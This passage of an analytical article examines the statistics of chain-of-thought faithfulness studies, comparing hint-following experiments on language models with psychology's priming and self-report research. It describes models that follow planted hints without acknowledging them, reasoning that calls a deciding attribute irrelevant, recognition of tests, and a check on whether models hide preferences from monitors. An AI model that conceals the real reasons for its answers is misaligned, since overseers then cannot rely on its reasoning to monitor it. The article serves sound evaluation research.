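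A hint that shifts answers by 30 points, with 32% of pairs moving toward the hinted option and 2% away from it, needs only about 27. Because the effect is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Researchers who test many cues at once need more still, because they have to set a stricter threshold to limit false positives:

| Effect | Discordant pairs | Pairs needed at p < 0.05 | Pairs needed at p < 0.001 |
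|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 10% | 870 | 1,890 |
| 3 points | 20% | 1,740 | 3,790 |
| 6 points | 10% | 216 | 470 |
| 30 points | 34% | 27 | 61 |

Pairing greatly reduces the number of applications needed, because each application serves as its own comparison and differences among applicants do not obscure the effect. If researchers instead compared separate sets of applications, as priming experiments compared separate groups of people, they would need about 4,400 applications in each set to detect a 3-percentage-point effect when the model accepts around half.

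### Many runs, fewer observations

These calculations assume that every pair is an independent observation, but Young's 35,856 hinted runs are not independent. Each model answered 498 questions with six different hints. All six hints on a question pointed to the same incorrect option, and all six results were compared with the same baseline run. If a model was about equally likely to choose that option or the correct one, several of the hints may change its answer, whereas perhaps none will if it almost always chooses the correct one. Redwood Research makes the same point about its own replication, in which the six measurements for each question are not independent data points.

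Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters, from 0 for unrelated observations to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 observations per cluster, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size to 29% of the number of observations.

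For one of Young's models, with 2,988 hinted runs and a follow rate of 30%, different correlations would give:

| Correlation among hints on one question | Effective sample | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,988 | ±1.6 points |
| 0.1 | 1,992 | ±2.0 points |
| 0.5 | 854 | ±3.1 points |
| 1 | 498 | ±4.0 points |

Even in the worst case, the margin of error is far too small to account for a 30% follow rate. Clustering matters more when researchers compare models whose rates differ by only a few percentage points.

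Researchers can account for the correlation using the scores themselves, without having to guess it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to calculate a clustered standard error by adding a term that grows when scores in the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average. The software library *evalci* (2026) instead repeatedly resamples whole clusters at random and measures how much the result varies. Neither approach solves the problem of having few questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual error bars are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. In its simulations of clustered questions, only a Bayesian method that modeled the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

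Large totals can also hide small subgroups. The acknowledgment rate uses only cases where the hint influenced the answer. Young's hint about the model's own earlier answer produced 650 such cases across 12 models, or about 54 per model. An acknowledgment rate of 35% based on 54 cases has a margin of error of about 13 points. The problem was worse when Redwood Research tested hints that pointed to the correct answer, because such a hint can change an answer only if the model was wrong without it. That left between 14 and 63 questions for most models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. With 14 questions, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 26 points. Redwood cautions against reading much into differences between models on this test.

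Asking more questions also doesn't make up for testing few models, because each model counts as one cluster when the conclusion is about models in general. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of roughly 50 clusters for the standard corrections to work properly. It notes that with 11 to 20 models, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. Young tested 12 models and Dhoot and colleagues tested 11, so both studies fall in that range. Thousands of questions can establish that a particular model follows hints, but the gap between 20% and 45% shows how poorly one model's rate predicts another's.

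### Hints carry information

A large effect from a trivial cause deserves suspicion, and part of the case against old-age priming was that a few words seemed to slow people by a standard deviation. A hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is B" is not a trivial cause, because it gives a reason to choose B. Someone who trusted the professor and had no idea of the answer would be sensible to choose B.

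The closest well-studied effect in people is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they considered beforehand. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested anchoring and two priming effects in the same study, with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. For anchoring, participants estimated quantities such as the height of Mount Everest after receiving a number that was clearly too high or too low. One priming test examined whether photographs containing an American flag made Americans more conservative, and the other examined whether a faint background picture of money made people more supportive of the existing social system.

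| Effect | Original d | Replication d |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, four questions | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| Flag priming | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Money priming | 0.80 | −0.02 |

All four anchoring questions gave significant results in every sample. Researchers tested all these effects in the same laboratories and on the same websites, so poor replication skills can't explain why only the priming effects vanished.

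Anchoring also weakens as the number becomes less relevant. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, found a large average difference of 0.83 standard deviations between estimates made after high and low anchors. The effect was smaller or absent when people came across the number without comparing it with the quantity they had to estimate, or when the number measured something else, such as length before a judgment of weight. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, also found smaller effects for anchors that gave less information about the right answer.

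Hints to language models show a similar gradient. Young used each cue in 5,976 runs:

| Cue | Influenced cases | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer supposedly taken from the key without authorization | 3,232 | 54% |
| Answer the automated grader supposedly expects | 2,829 | 47% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 34% |
| Answer key in a block of data | 1,531 | 26% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 11% |
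| Hinted option moved to position A | 186 | 3% |

Moving an option to the top of the list had by far the smallest effect, and it gives no information about whether the option is correct. A visual cue can have a much larger effect if it carries information about the answer. Redwood Research gave models ten worked examples in which a small black square marked the option chosen as the answer, then used the square to mark an incorrect option in the real question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the square on 24% of the eligible questions.

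Models may not follow hints only because of the information they contain. Young's unauthorized-access hint also told the model to use the answer, so its high follow rate may partly reflect instruction-following. If models treated hints as advice, they should also follow them more often when they are unsure. Redwood Research did find that almost every model followed incorrect hints more often on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on the easier MMLU. But when Dhoot and colleagues removed the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could not reliably answer, how often it followed a simple hint barely changed.

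Gender, ethnicity and writing style do not tell the model which decision to make, as advice does, and their effects are correspondingly small. They are part of the application under review, so they are not purely incidental, and a skill such as fluency in Spanish could be a legitimate reason to hire someone. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the effects are also small because models tend to mention larger biases, and the study's method excludes any bias that models mention often.

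Treating hints as information makes high follow rates easier to believe but less remarkable, since a person or a model can take a professor's advice openly. The size of the follow rate doesn't explain why the written reasoning so often leaves that advice out, and this omission is what needs explaining.

### Which results are near the limit of detection

The small-sample problem does not affect Young's follow rates. Detecting a 30-point effect takes about 27 pairs, and each model answered 498 questions, so the study is large enough to detect such effects even with any plausible amount of clustering. Any remaining doubt is about whether the hint caused the changes, which a larger sample cannot resolve.

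The estimates from Dhoot and colleagues are less certain because they used only 60 questions per model. If 2% of pairs move away from the hinted answer, a test with 60 pairs has 80% power only for effects of about 16 points or more. The 38-point result for GPT-5.5 is well above that, though its size is uncertain by 10 points or more. The 3-point results for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 are well below it, and on their own they are consistent with no unacknowledged hint-following. But all 11 models showed a positive difference. If none had a real effect and each was equally likely to land above or below zero, that would happen about once in 2,000 attempts. The real odds are less extreme because four of the models are Geminis and may behave alike.

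The application biases are closest to the limit of what the tests could reliably detect. Arcuschin and colleagues tested dozens of attributes per model and set a threshold of about p < 0.001 to allow for this. They calculated that a typical test with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs had 80% power only for effects of at least 4 to 5 points, but the median bias they reported was 3.1 points. The calculation assumes that 20% of pairs are discordant. The actual share ranged from 5% to 20%, so some tests were more sensitive than the calculation implies, but others probably reached the threshold partly by chance.

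Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because their strict thresholds hide borderline cases. This is reasonable for the number of biases, but not for the size of the ones they report. Estimates that chance has pushed upward are more likely to pass a strict threshold, as happened in the small priming studies. If a true bias of 3 points is tested on 1,500 pairs with a threshold of p < 0.001, the significant results will average about 3.5 points when 10% of pairs are discordant and about 4.5 when 20% are. This exaggeration is milder than in a study of old-age priming with 15 people per group, and significant results would extremely rarely have the wrong sign.

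The published 95% confidence intervals make the biases look weaker than they are. Only 35 of the 52 intervals exclude zero, even though all 52 reported biases passed the much stricter McNemar test. The intervals are too wide because they were calculated with a method for two independent groups, which ignores the pairing. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. The published interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, but the p-value from the paired test, less than one in a million, implies an interval of roughly 2.2 to 5.2.

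The biases were also consistent in direction, with all 22 gender biases favoring women and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoring minorities. These 43 findings are not independent, because the researchers often tested several versions of the same attribute on the same applications. When they repeated the loan experiment five times with one model, Gemma 3 12B, a gender bias appeared every time and a preference for proficient English four times, and no bias reversed direction. The evidence for the direction of these biases is therefore considerably better than the evidence for their exact size.

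## Did the cue change the answer?

Even a follow rate measured to within a few points over thousands of runs includes every switch to the hinted option, whatever the cause. Some of those switches would have happened without the hint. A hint also changes the prompt in other ways, such as by making it longer. To claim that a cue changed the answer, researchers need to know what the model would have done without it.

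### Switches that happen by chance

Suppose a model answers four-option questions correctly 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options. Without a hint, it chooses any given wrong option 3.3% of the time. If researchers add a hint pointing to that option and the model then chooses it 13.3% of the time, the hint has raised the rate by 10 points. The other 3.3 points, a quarter of the answers that match the hint, would have occurred anyway.

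Young's rule counts a hinted answer as influenced only if the baseline answer was different, but this removes few chance matches. If the two runs are independent, the model in the example still switches to the hinted option by chance on 3.2% of questions. Because Young used one baseline answer for all six hints, a single fluke in that baseline could create up to six false cases of influence.

Real models don't spread their errors evenly. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave three small models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Without the sentence, the models chose that option about 22% of the time, partly because they tend to favor options near the top of the list. Adding the sentence raised that rate by 64 to 68 points. This is a very large effect, but about a quarter of the hinted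 answers would be expected even without the sentence.

When hints are weak, ignoring chance can reverse a comparison. Dhoot and colleagues tested the model OLMo-3 at several stages of training. With a hint, the pretrained version chose the planted answer in 11% of runs and the finished version in 10%. Subtracting how often each version chose that answer without a hint left an effect of 4 points for the pretrained version and 7 for the finished one. The pretrained version often wrote empty or rambling reasoning, so its result is weak evidence about hints.

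Young tried to limit random variation by having the software always pick the most probable next piece of text. When Redwood Research used this setting with DeepSeek-R1, the outputs still varied a good deal from run to run. Even a perfectly repeatable model can be so close to a tie between two options that any change to the prompt changes its answer.

### What chance does to the acknowledgment rate

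Chance switching does little to weaken the conclusion that strong hints change answers. It distorts the acknowledgment rate more, because a chance switch looks like hidden influence when the model doesn't mention the hint.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, calculated how large the distortion can be. Let p₀ be the rate at which the model gives the hinted answer without the hint, and p₁ the rate with it. The hint must have caused at least this share of the hinted answers:

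R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

In the opening example, R is 0.75. This is a minimum because the hint may also stop the model from choosing the hinted option in some runs. If it does, the hint caused more hinted answers than the net increase.

Now let A be the acknowledgment rate among all hinted answers. The acknowledgment rate among answers that the hint really caused lies between these limits, which cannot go below 0 or above 1:

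(A + R − 1) ÷ R and A ÷ R

Suppose the model in the example completes 1,000 hinted runs and gives the hinted answer in 133 of them. The hint caused 100 of these answers, and the other 33 occurred by chance. A judge finds acknowledgments in 80 of the 133, or 60%. If all 80 belong to answers the hint caused, the acknowledgment rate for those answers is 80%. But the model may also have cited the professor in all 33 chance cases, perhaps to confirm an answer it had already reached. That would leave only 47 acknowledgments for the 100 answers the hint caused, a rate of 47%. More runs would not narrow this range, because we still wouldn't know which answers the hint caused.

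Studies that correct for chance typically report only the upper limit. Fu and colleagues found that scores based on the upper and lower limits can move in opposite directions. After they trained the model Qwen3.5-4B to write reasoning that is easier to monitor, a score based on the upper limit rose by 12 points on one type of task, while the same score based on the lower limit fell by 6.

Young made no correction for chance. The weakest hint, which only moved the hinted option to position A, gives a rough idea of how much chance might matter, since it still produced 186 influenced cases. If each text hint also gained 186 cases by chance, and none of those contained an acknowledgment, the rates would change as follows:

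| Hint | Influenced cases | Acknowledgment rate | Rate without 186 chance cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 36% | 50% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 54% | 59% |
| Answer taken without authorization | 3,232 | 79% | 84% |

Chance could explain a large part of the lowest rate, but adjusting for it would not change the order of the hints or bring any of them close to full acknowledgment.

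### Why correct hints are worse

Researchers can test correct hints only on questions that the model got wrong in the baseline run. This can lead to regression to the mean. When people select cases for an extreme first result, the second result tends to be less extreme because the first was partly luck.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It gets about 30 wrong on the first run. If researchers ask those 30 again, it will get about 21 right. If the second prompt had included a correct hint that the model ignored, researchers would have counted all 21 answers as influenced by the hint, even though the model had no influence to acknowledge in its reasoning.

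Real errors are usually more persistent than this, but many disappear on a second try. When Redwood Research repeated the unhinted questions that two Claude models had answered incorrectly, Sonnet 4.5 gave the correct answer about 15% of the time and Opus 4.1 about 31%.

Redwood Research had used an older correction for chance, from the study by Chen and colleagues on which Young modeled the hints. It estimates chance switches from how often the model switches to an option that is neither its baseline answer nor the hinted one. It assumes that chance switches are spread evenly across the options, so the hinted option should receive as many as each of the others. The corrected rate is the acknowledgment rate divided by the share of switches to the hinted option that chance doesn't explain.

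The assumption is tolerable for incorrect hints, although a preference for early options already strains it. It fails for correct hints because a model that abandons a wrong answer tends to move to the right one, which is also the hinted one. Take 100 questions that a model got wrong the first time:

| Second answer | Without a hint | With a correct hint |
|---|---|---|
| The correct option | 30 | 50 |
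| One of the two other wrong options | 10 | 10 |
| The same wrong option as before | 60 | 40 |

The hint caused 20 of the 50 correct answers. If the model acknowledges the hint in all 20, its measured acknowledgment rate is only 40%, because the other 30 correct answers had nothing to do with the hint. Under the older correction, 10 switches to two other options imply that chance accounts for 5 of the 50. This raises the rate to 44%, so a model that acknowledged every real influence would still appear to leave out more than half of them.

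To find out how much this mattered, Redwood Research sampled five answers without a hint for each question a model had missed, and dropped the question if any of the five was correct. This removed about 41% of the questions. Before the check, all thirty models acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 points. Afterward, all thirty still did, but the median gap fell to 19 points.

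Spontaneous corrections probably explain much of that drop, although removing so many questions also left a harder set. The check misses some cases, since a question the model gets right 15% of the time has roughly an even chance of staying in the set. The remaining gap may also depend on how the judge treats a model that mentions a correct hint but works out the answer without it.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) deliberately uses correct hints. A model rarely gives a particular wrong answer on its own, so a monitor could tell from the answer alone that the model had followed an incorrect hint. A correct answer is weaker evidence that the model used the hint, so the test depends more on the reasoning. This is a sensible way to test monitors, but the study compares only one response with the hint to one without it, so its results can't show whether a model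 that switched to the correct answer followed the hint or corrected its own mistake.

*CRoS* (2026) avoids the problem by giving only incorrect hints, and only on questions that the model first answered correctly. It also uses open-ended questions, which make a chance match unlikely. For example, the probability of exactly two heads in six coin tosses is 0.234375, but the hint gives 0.24609375. One model wrote out the right multiplication, 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, and then reported the hinted number as the product. Random variation is an implausible explanation for that match. Open-ended questions don't help with correct hints, because a model that calculates correctly will reach the hinted number anyway.

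### Choosing which questions to count

A model may take a hint simply because it cannot answer the question, so Dhoot and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly in at least two of four tries. They also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash without this competence filter. The filter barely changed how often the model followed simple hints, but it roughly halved how often the model followed complex ones, which took a small calculation to decode, such as adding the positions of letters in the alphabet.

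The rate may have halved for two reasons. A model that is guessing is more likely to land on the planted option by luck, and it also has more reason to take advice. The filter removes both kinds of case, so the lower rate describes a different set of questions and is not just a cleaner measurement. The result for simple hints is easier to interpret, because Gemini 2.5 Flash followed them even on questions it could usually answer. But two correct answers out of four is a weak requirement, since a model guessing at random among four options would meet it on 26% of questions.

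Choosing questions because the hint seemed to work on them distorts the results more seriously. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes running each problem four times with a hint and four times without, or eight times each for some hints, and skipping problems where the measured effect was zero or negative. If a hint does nothing and a model picks the hinted option half the time either way, four runs of each kind will still make the hint appear to work on 36% of problems, with an average apparent effect of 38 percentage points on those problems. Small priming studies exaggerated effects in much the same way when only significant results were published.

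More runs make this selection much more reliable. Macar and colleagues ran each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, and kept the 40 questions on which the hint raised the hinted answer's share by more than 10 percentage points. If the hint had no effect, a question on which the model chose the hinted option half the time would still be kept about 7% of the time. A question on which it chose that option only 5% of the time would almost never be kept. Macar and colleagues then drew new runs for their main analysis. Using one set of runs to choose the questions and another to measure the effect is the general remedy, because chance differences in the first set don't carry over to the second.

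A study needs many runs to measure a hint's effect on one question, but far fewer per question to measure the average effect across many. In the example where a hint raises the rate from 3.3% to 13.3%, four runs per condition on one question estimate the effect with a standard error of about 19 points, and 100 runs reduce it to about 4. With 500 such questions, one run of each per condition gives a standard error of 1.7 points. Single runs can therefore measure the average effect well, provided that researchers subtract one overall rate from the other and do not treat each switch as proof of influence.

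Researchers need repeated runs to learn which questions a cue affects. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) calculates the minimum share of successes due to a cue separately for each question. This allows for differences in difficulty but makes each estimate noisier. Even then, separate runs with and without a cue generally show only what share of answers the cue caused, not whether it caused any particular one.

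### Other changes that come with a cue

Subtracting the unhinted rate accounts for random variation, but it can't show which feature of the hinted prompt mattered, because any added text may shift a model's answers. *The Quine Test* (2026) measured this effect while studying how models respond to descriptions of themselves. The consistency score was 0.979 when a set of questions was repeated with nothing added. It fell to 0.954 after an unrelated passage about ocean currents, to 0.943 after one about everyday scenes, and to 0.918 after the model's own self-description. Irrelevant text of the same length therefore produced about 40% to 60% of the drop that a reader might have attributed to the self-description.

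The unrelated passages served as placebos, which are additions that resemble the cue but carry no information about the answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* included a simple placebo, the phrase "Please answer this question:" at the start of the prompt. It changed 1% to 4% of answers, even though the software always picked the most probable next piece of text. The table compares this with two of the study's hints:

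| Model | Neutral phrase | Professor's opinion | Own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.4% | 8.1% | 2.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 4.0% | 15.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 7.0% | 8.9% |

Most of the hints clearly changed answers more often than the placebo, a neutral phrase. The comparison probably understates the difference, because only about a third of the placebo's switches would have landed on the hinted option if they were spread evenly over the other options. But Gemini switched to its supposed earlier answer only 2.2% of the time (±0.9 points). The judge found no acknowledgments in those cases, but this is weak evidence of hidden influence because some of the switches may have been due to chance.

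A good placebo matches the cue's length, position and format, and a four-word phrase is a poor match for a sentence about a professor. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of how context affects factual answers, uses stricter controls. Across 295 cases, it places the same cue early, late or in a separate turn of the conversation, and adds filler text to equalize length. It also compares 12 independently written versions of a misleading prompt with the standard wording. The filler does not resemble natural conversation, so even these controls change more than the cue's position.

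A placebo can also act as a cue. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had language models choose between two summaries of a document. In one condition, they attached badges that sounded credible but gave no information about quality. The badges alone shifted the verdicts of several models, so a study that used them as its neutral comparison would underestimate the effect of real labels.

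Reordering the options creates a similar difficulty. Young's reordering hint moved the hinted option to position A, but it also moved at least one other option. A model that switched its answer might tend to pick early options, or it might have been close to a tie that any new order would have broken. Researchers could separate these explanations by also testing orders that put the hinted option elsewhere.

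For a verbal hint, the closest comparison is often the same hint naming a different option. "A professor thinks the answer is C" has the same length and tone as "A professor thinks the answer is B," so a difference in how often the model answers B must come from the option named. Eftekharizadeh used only questions with at least two wrong options so that every cue had such a counterpart.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with opposing cues. The prompts revealed a user's preference, such as liberal or conservative politics, and then asked about a matter such as a county vote on resettling refugees. Across conditions, 43% to 58% of the answers followed the preference. That range is hard to interpret by itself. Each scenario appeared equally often with each preference,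 so a model that took sides without regard to the cue could still match it half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the cue. Comparing answers under opposing cues would measure the influence more directly.

### When the model recognizes a test

People in psychology experiments sometimes guess what a study is about and change their behavior to fit or defy the hypothesis. Something similar can happen with language models, whose reasoning sometimes includes remarks that a prompt looks like a test. A leaked answer key or a professor's unexplained opinion might make a prompt look like one. The model could then reject the hint as a trap, adopt it as the answer the tester wants, or discuss it more openly than usual. The hint would still have changed the answer, but the result might not carry over to ordinary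 use.

Gema and colleagues had a language model read each chain of thought and flag signs that the evaluated model recognized it was being tested. For 11 of the 15 models, such signs appeared in fewer than 5% of transcripts in every condition. They were most common when the user's message stated the preference outright, reaching 14.1% for Kimi K2.6 and 12.6% for Inkling.

The researchers dropped the flagged transcripts from most of their analyses. This removed 2.7% of transcripts with the cue in the user's message and 0.9% of those with the cue in a software tool's output, such as email search results. Their main finding was that models more often state a decision to follow the preference when it appears in the user's message than when it comes through a tool. Dropping the flagged transcripts reduced that difference by no more than 0.2 percentage points in any model.

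This is good evidence that openly stated suspicion did not produce the result. It is weaker evidence about suspicion the model didn't write down, because the check relies on the same written reasoning that the researchers suspect is incomplete. Doyen and colleagues used a stronger method to study experimenters' expectations by manipulating them directly. Researchers could do the same here by varying how much the same question looks like a test and seeing whether the hint's effect changes.

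## When is a cue really left out of the reasoning?

A hint that changes an answer is hidden only if the chain of thought leaves it out, and a person or program has to judge whether the hint was left out. Psychologists faced the same problem when they asked people what had influenced them, and their tests could make influences look more hidden than they were.

### What people say about their own reasons

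Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had 81 students memorize pairs of words that might prompt particular answers to later questions. For example, they expected the pair "ocean-moon" to make students say "Tide" when naming a detergent. Across eight tests, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers.

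Some explanations that left out the pairs may have been correct. Students gave the expected answer 10% of the time without the cue, so the cue caused only about half of the expected answers among students who had seen it. Nisbett and Wilson accounted for this with an "awareness ratio", which divides the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the cue had influenced. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244% across the eight answers, so for some answers far more students reported an influence than the cue was estimated to have influenced.

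People can also credit the wrong cause. In a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at the same time. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most people soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier first showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the real hint had helped.

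Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behavior by judging which causes seem plausible, without observing the process that produced it. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people misreport their reasons in general.

Unlike these explanations, a chain of thought is written before the answer, so it doesn't depend on memory afterward. In most hint studies, nobody asks the model about the hint. Its failure to mention the hint is therefore more like the students' first explanations, in which almost nobody mentioned the word pairs, than their replies to the direct question. A model that doesn't mention a hint might still report its influence if someone asked.

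### Insensitive tests of awareness

Priming researchers often tested awareness with a few questions at the end of a session, such as whether participants had noticed a connection between the tasks. Someone who had half noticed the theme, or thought it not worth mentioning, could easily be counted as unaware. In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks argue that weak measures of awareness undermine much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions. In a response, Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that the quality of the measure limits the evidence, but they think the critique understates how much evidence there is.

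One weakness of awareness tests is low statistical power. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes a meta-analysis of 67 experiments on contextual cuing, a form of learning from repeated visual patterns. None of the experiments found significant awareness of the patterns, and the researchers concluded that participants had learned unconsciously. But the combined data showed some awareness (effect size d = 0.16, interval 0.10 to 0.22). The individual awareness tests had only about 20% power on average, so most would have missed a real effect.

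Researchers can also mistake a conscious effect for an unconscious one if they pick out the "unaware" participants or trials afterward and analyze only those. Suppose a briefly flashed word speeds up people's responses by 100 milliseconds when they see it and has no effect when they don't. They see it half the time, but 20% of their reports about seeing it are wrong. They will then have seen the word on a fifth of the trials they report as "unseen". Responses on those "unseen" trials will be 20 milliseconds faster on average, even though the word has no unconscious effect.

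Shanks found the same pattern in a simulation of 200 people in which a single underlying quantity determined both performance and awareness. The average performance score was 101, where zero meant no effect, and the people with no measured awareness still averaged 64. If the awareness test were no better than a coin toss, the people it labeled "unaware" would perform as well as everyone else.

Researchers dispute how much of the published evidence this explains. In *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021) used simulations to argue that Shanks overestimates the problem. A reply, *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, defends the original concern.

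In a hint study, the judge takes the place of the awareness test. A judge that tossed a coin would label about half of the influenced cases unverbalized, even if every chain of thought credited the professor's hint. But unlike a participant's passing awareness, a chain of thought is saved as text, so researchers can give it to several judges and compare their decisions with human judgments.

### Mention, dependence and concealment

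Judges disagree partly because "leaving out the cue" can mean different things:

- **Mention:** the text refers to the cue.
- **Dependence:** the text says that the cue was a reason for the answer.
- **Concealment:** the text omits the cue in order to keep readers from learning about it.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gives an example of a model that mentions a hint without saying that its answer depends on it. The model writes that the professor suggested B, analyzes the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B, as if this were its own conclusion. That account is doubtful because the model chose a different answer without the hint, although the switch could also have happened by chance.

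Whether this is a hidden influence depends on what the reader needs to know. A supervisor who reads the text learns that the model had access to the professor's opinion and can check whether the chemistry is correct. But the text may mislead a researcher who wants to know why the model actually chose B.

Other studies use different criteria for deciding whether a chain of thought acknowledges the cue. Gema and colleagues require it to state an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference. Zaman and Srivastava require a clear statement that the cue influenced the answer, and their instructions tell the judge to reject a response that mentions the professor but says the model would have picked B anyway. Arcuschin and colleagues check whether the model cites an applicant's attribute as a factor in its decision. Repeating the attribute is not enough, but dismissing it as "not a factor"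 counts.

| Rule | Notes the cue, then reaches the same answer independently | Notes the cue, then calls it irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Young, word patterns | Acknowledged | Acknowledged |
| Young, Claude Sonnet 4 | Not acknowledged | Not acknowledged |
| Zaman and Srivastava | Not acknowledged | Not acknowledged |
| Gema and colleagues | Not acknowledged | Not acknowledged |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Not acknowledged | Acknowledged |

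How dismissals are counted matters most for Grok 4.1 Fast, which comments on demographics far more than the other models in the application study. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it often called such details irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues' stated rule counts these remarks as acknowledgment, which keeps the attribute off the list of unverbalized biases. But elsewhere they describe the same kind of remark as a source of error in their judge. If ethnicity affects a model's decision, reasoning that calls it irrelevant is more misleading than reasoning that doesn't mention it.

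None of these rules detects concealment, because a judge can see only that the cue is missing from the text. A model might leave it out because any short account of its computation is incomplete. To test whether a model omits a cue on purpose, researchers would have to change what the model stands to gain or lose by mentioning it. Gema and colleagues came close to this when they told models that someone would monitor their reasoning. The effects differed from model to model, which gives little support to the idea that models generally hide preferences from monitors. However, adding one instruction is a weak test of a model's purposes.

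### Three judges, the same 10,276 cases

Young measured how much the choice of judge matters by applying three methods to the influenced cases from *Lie to Me*:

- A program searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested." It found acknowledgments in 74.4% of cases.
- A two-stage pipeline used the same word patterns, then sent the cases without a match to three language models, which decided by majority vote. It found acknowledgments in 82.6%.
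- Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. It found acknowledgments in 69.7%.

The design explains part of this spread. The three-model panel reviewed only cases in which the word patterns had found nothing, so it could raise the rate but not lower it. Young also cut the reasoning to 4,000 characters before giving it to the panel, so the panel could not find an acknowledgment outside that portion.

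The judges disagreed most about the professor hint:

| Hint | Cases | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa | Neither found an acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 | 2.7% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 | 23.4% |
| Answer key in a block of data | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 | 20.2% |
| Answer the grader supposedly expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 | 11.2% |
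| Answer taken without authorization | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 | 7.3% |

The word patterns are missing from this comparison because their published rates for the five hints average about 82%, which is inconsistent with the overall rate of 74.4%.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. For the professor hint, the pipeline and Sonnet agreed on 56.5% of cases. If they had labeled cases "acknowledged" at random, at their actual rates of 97.3% and 53.9%, they would have agreed on 53.7%. Their agreement was therefore 2.8 points above chance out of a possible 46.3, which gives a kappa of 0.06.

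The judges almost always disagreed in the same direction, so this low figure doesn't mean they were answering at random. The pipeline found an acknowledgment in 883 cases where Sonnet found none, and the reverse happened in 2. Nearly every case that met Sonnet's stricter standard also met the pipeline's looser one, as one would expect if the pipeline was detecting mentions of the cue and Sonnet was detecting acknowledgments that the answer depended on it. The models left out the professor in about 3% of influenced cases by the pipeline's standard, and left out the professor's influence in 46% by Sonnet's.

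For the grader hint, the two judges disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 cases, or 19%, but their overall rates differ by only 3 percentage points because the disagreements went in both directions and mostly canceled out. Two studies can therefore report similar acknowledgment rates while counting different chains of thought as acknowledging the hint.

When the cue was an answer key hidden in a block of data, Sonnet was more lenient than the word-pattern check in judging whether a model had mentioned it. Young describes a model that chose the option "most consistent with the expected format." The phrase matched none of the word patterns, but Sonnet classified it as an indirect reference to the data block. A reader who had not seen the prompt would probably not guess from this phrase that the model had found an answer key.

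Across all five hints, the pipeline and Sonnet both classified 1,069 cases as having no acknowledgment, which is 10.4% of the influenced cases and 3.6% of all runs with a text hint. At least one of them classified 37.3% of the influenced cases this way. The 30% figure from Sonnet alone falls between 10.4% and 37.3%, and Young had no human labels to show which end of that range is closer to the truth.

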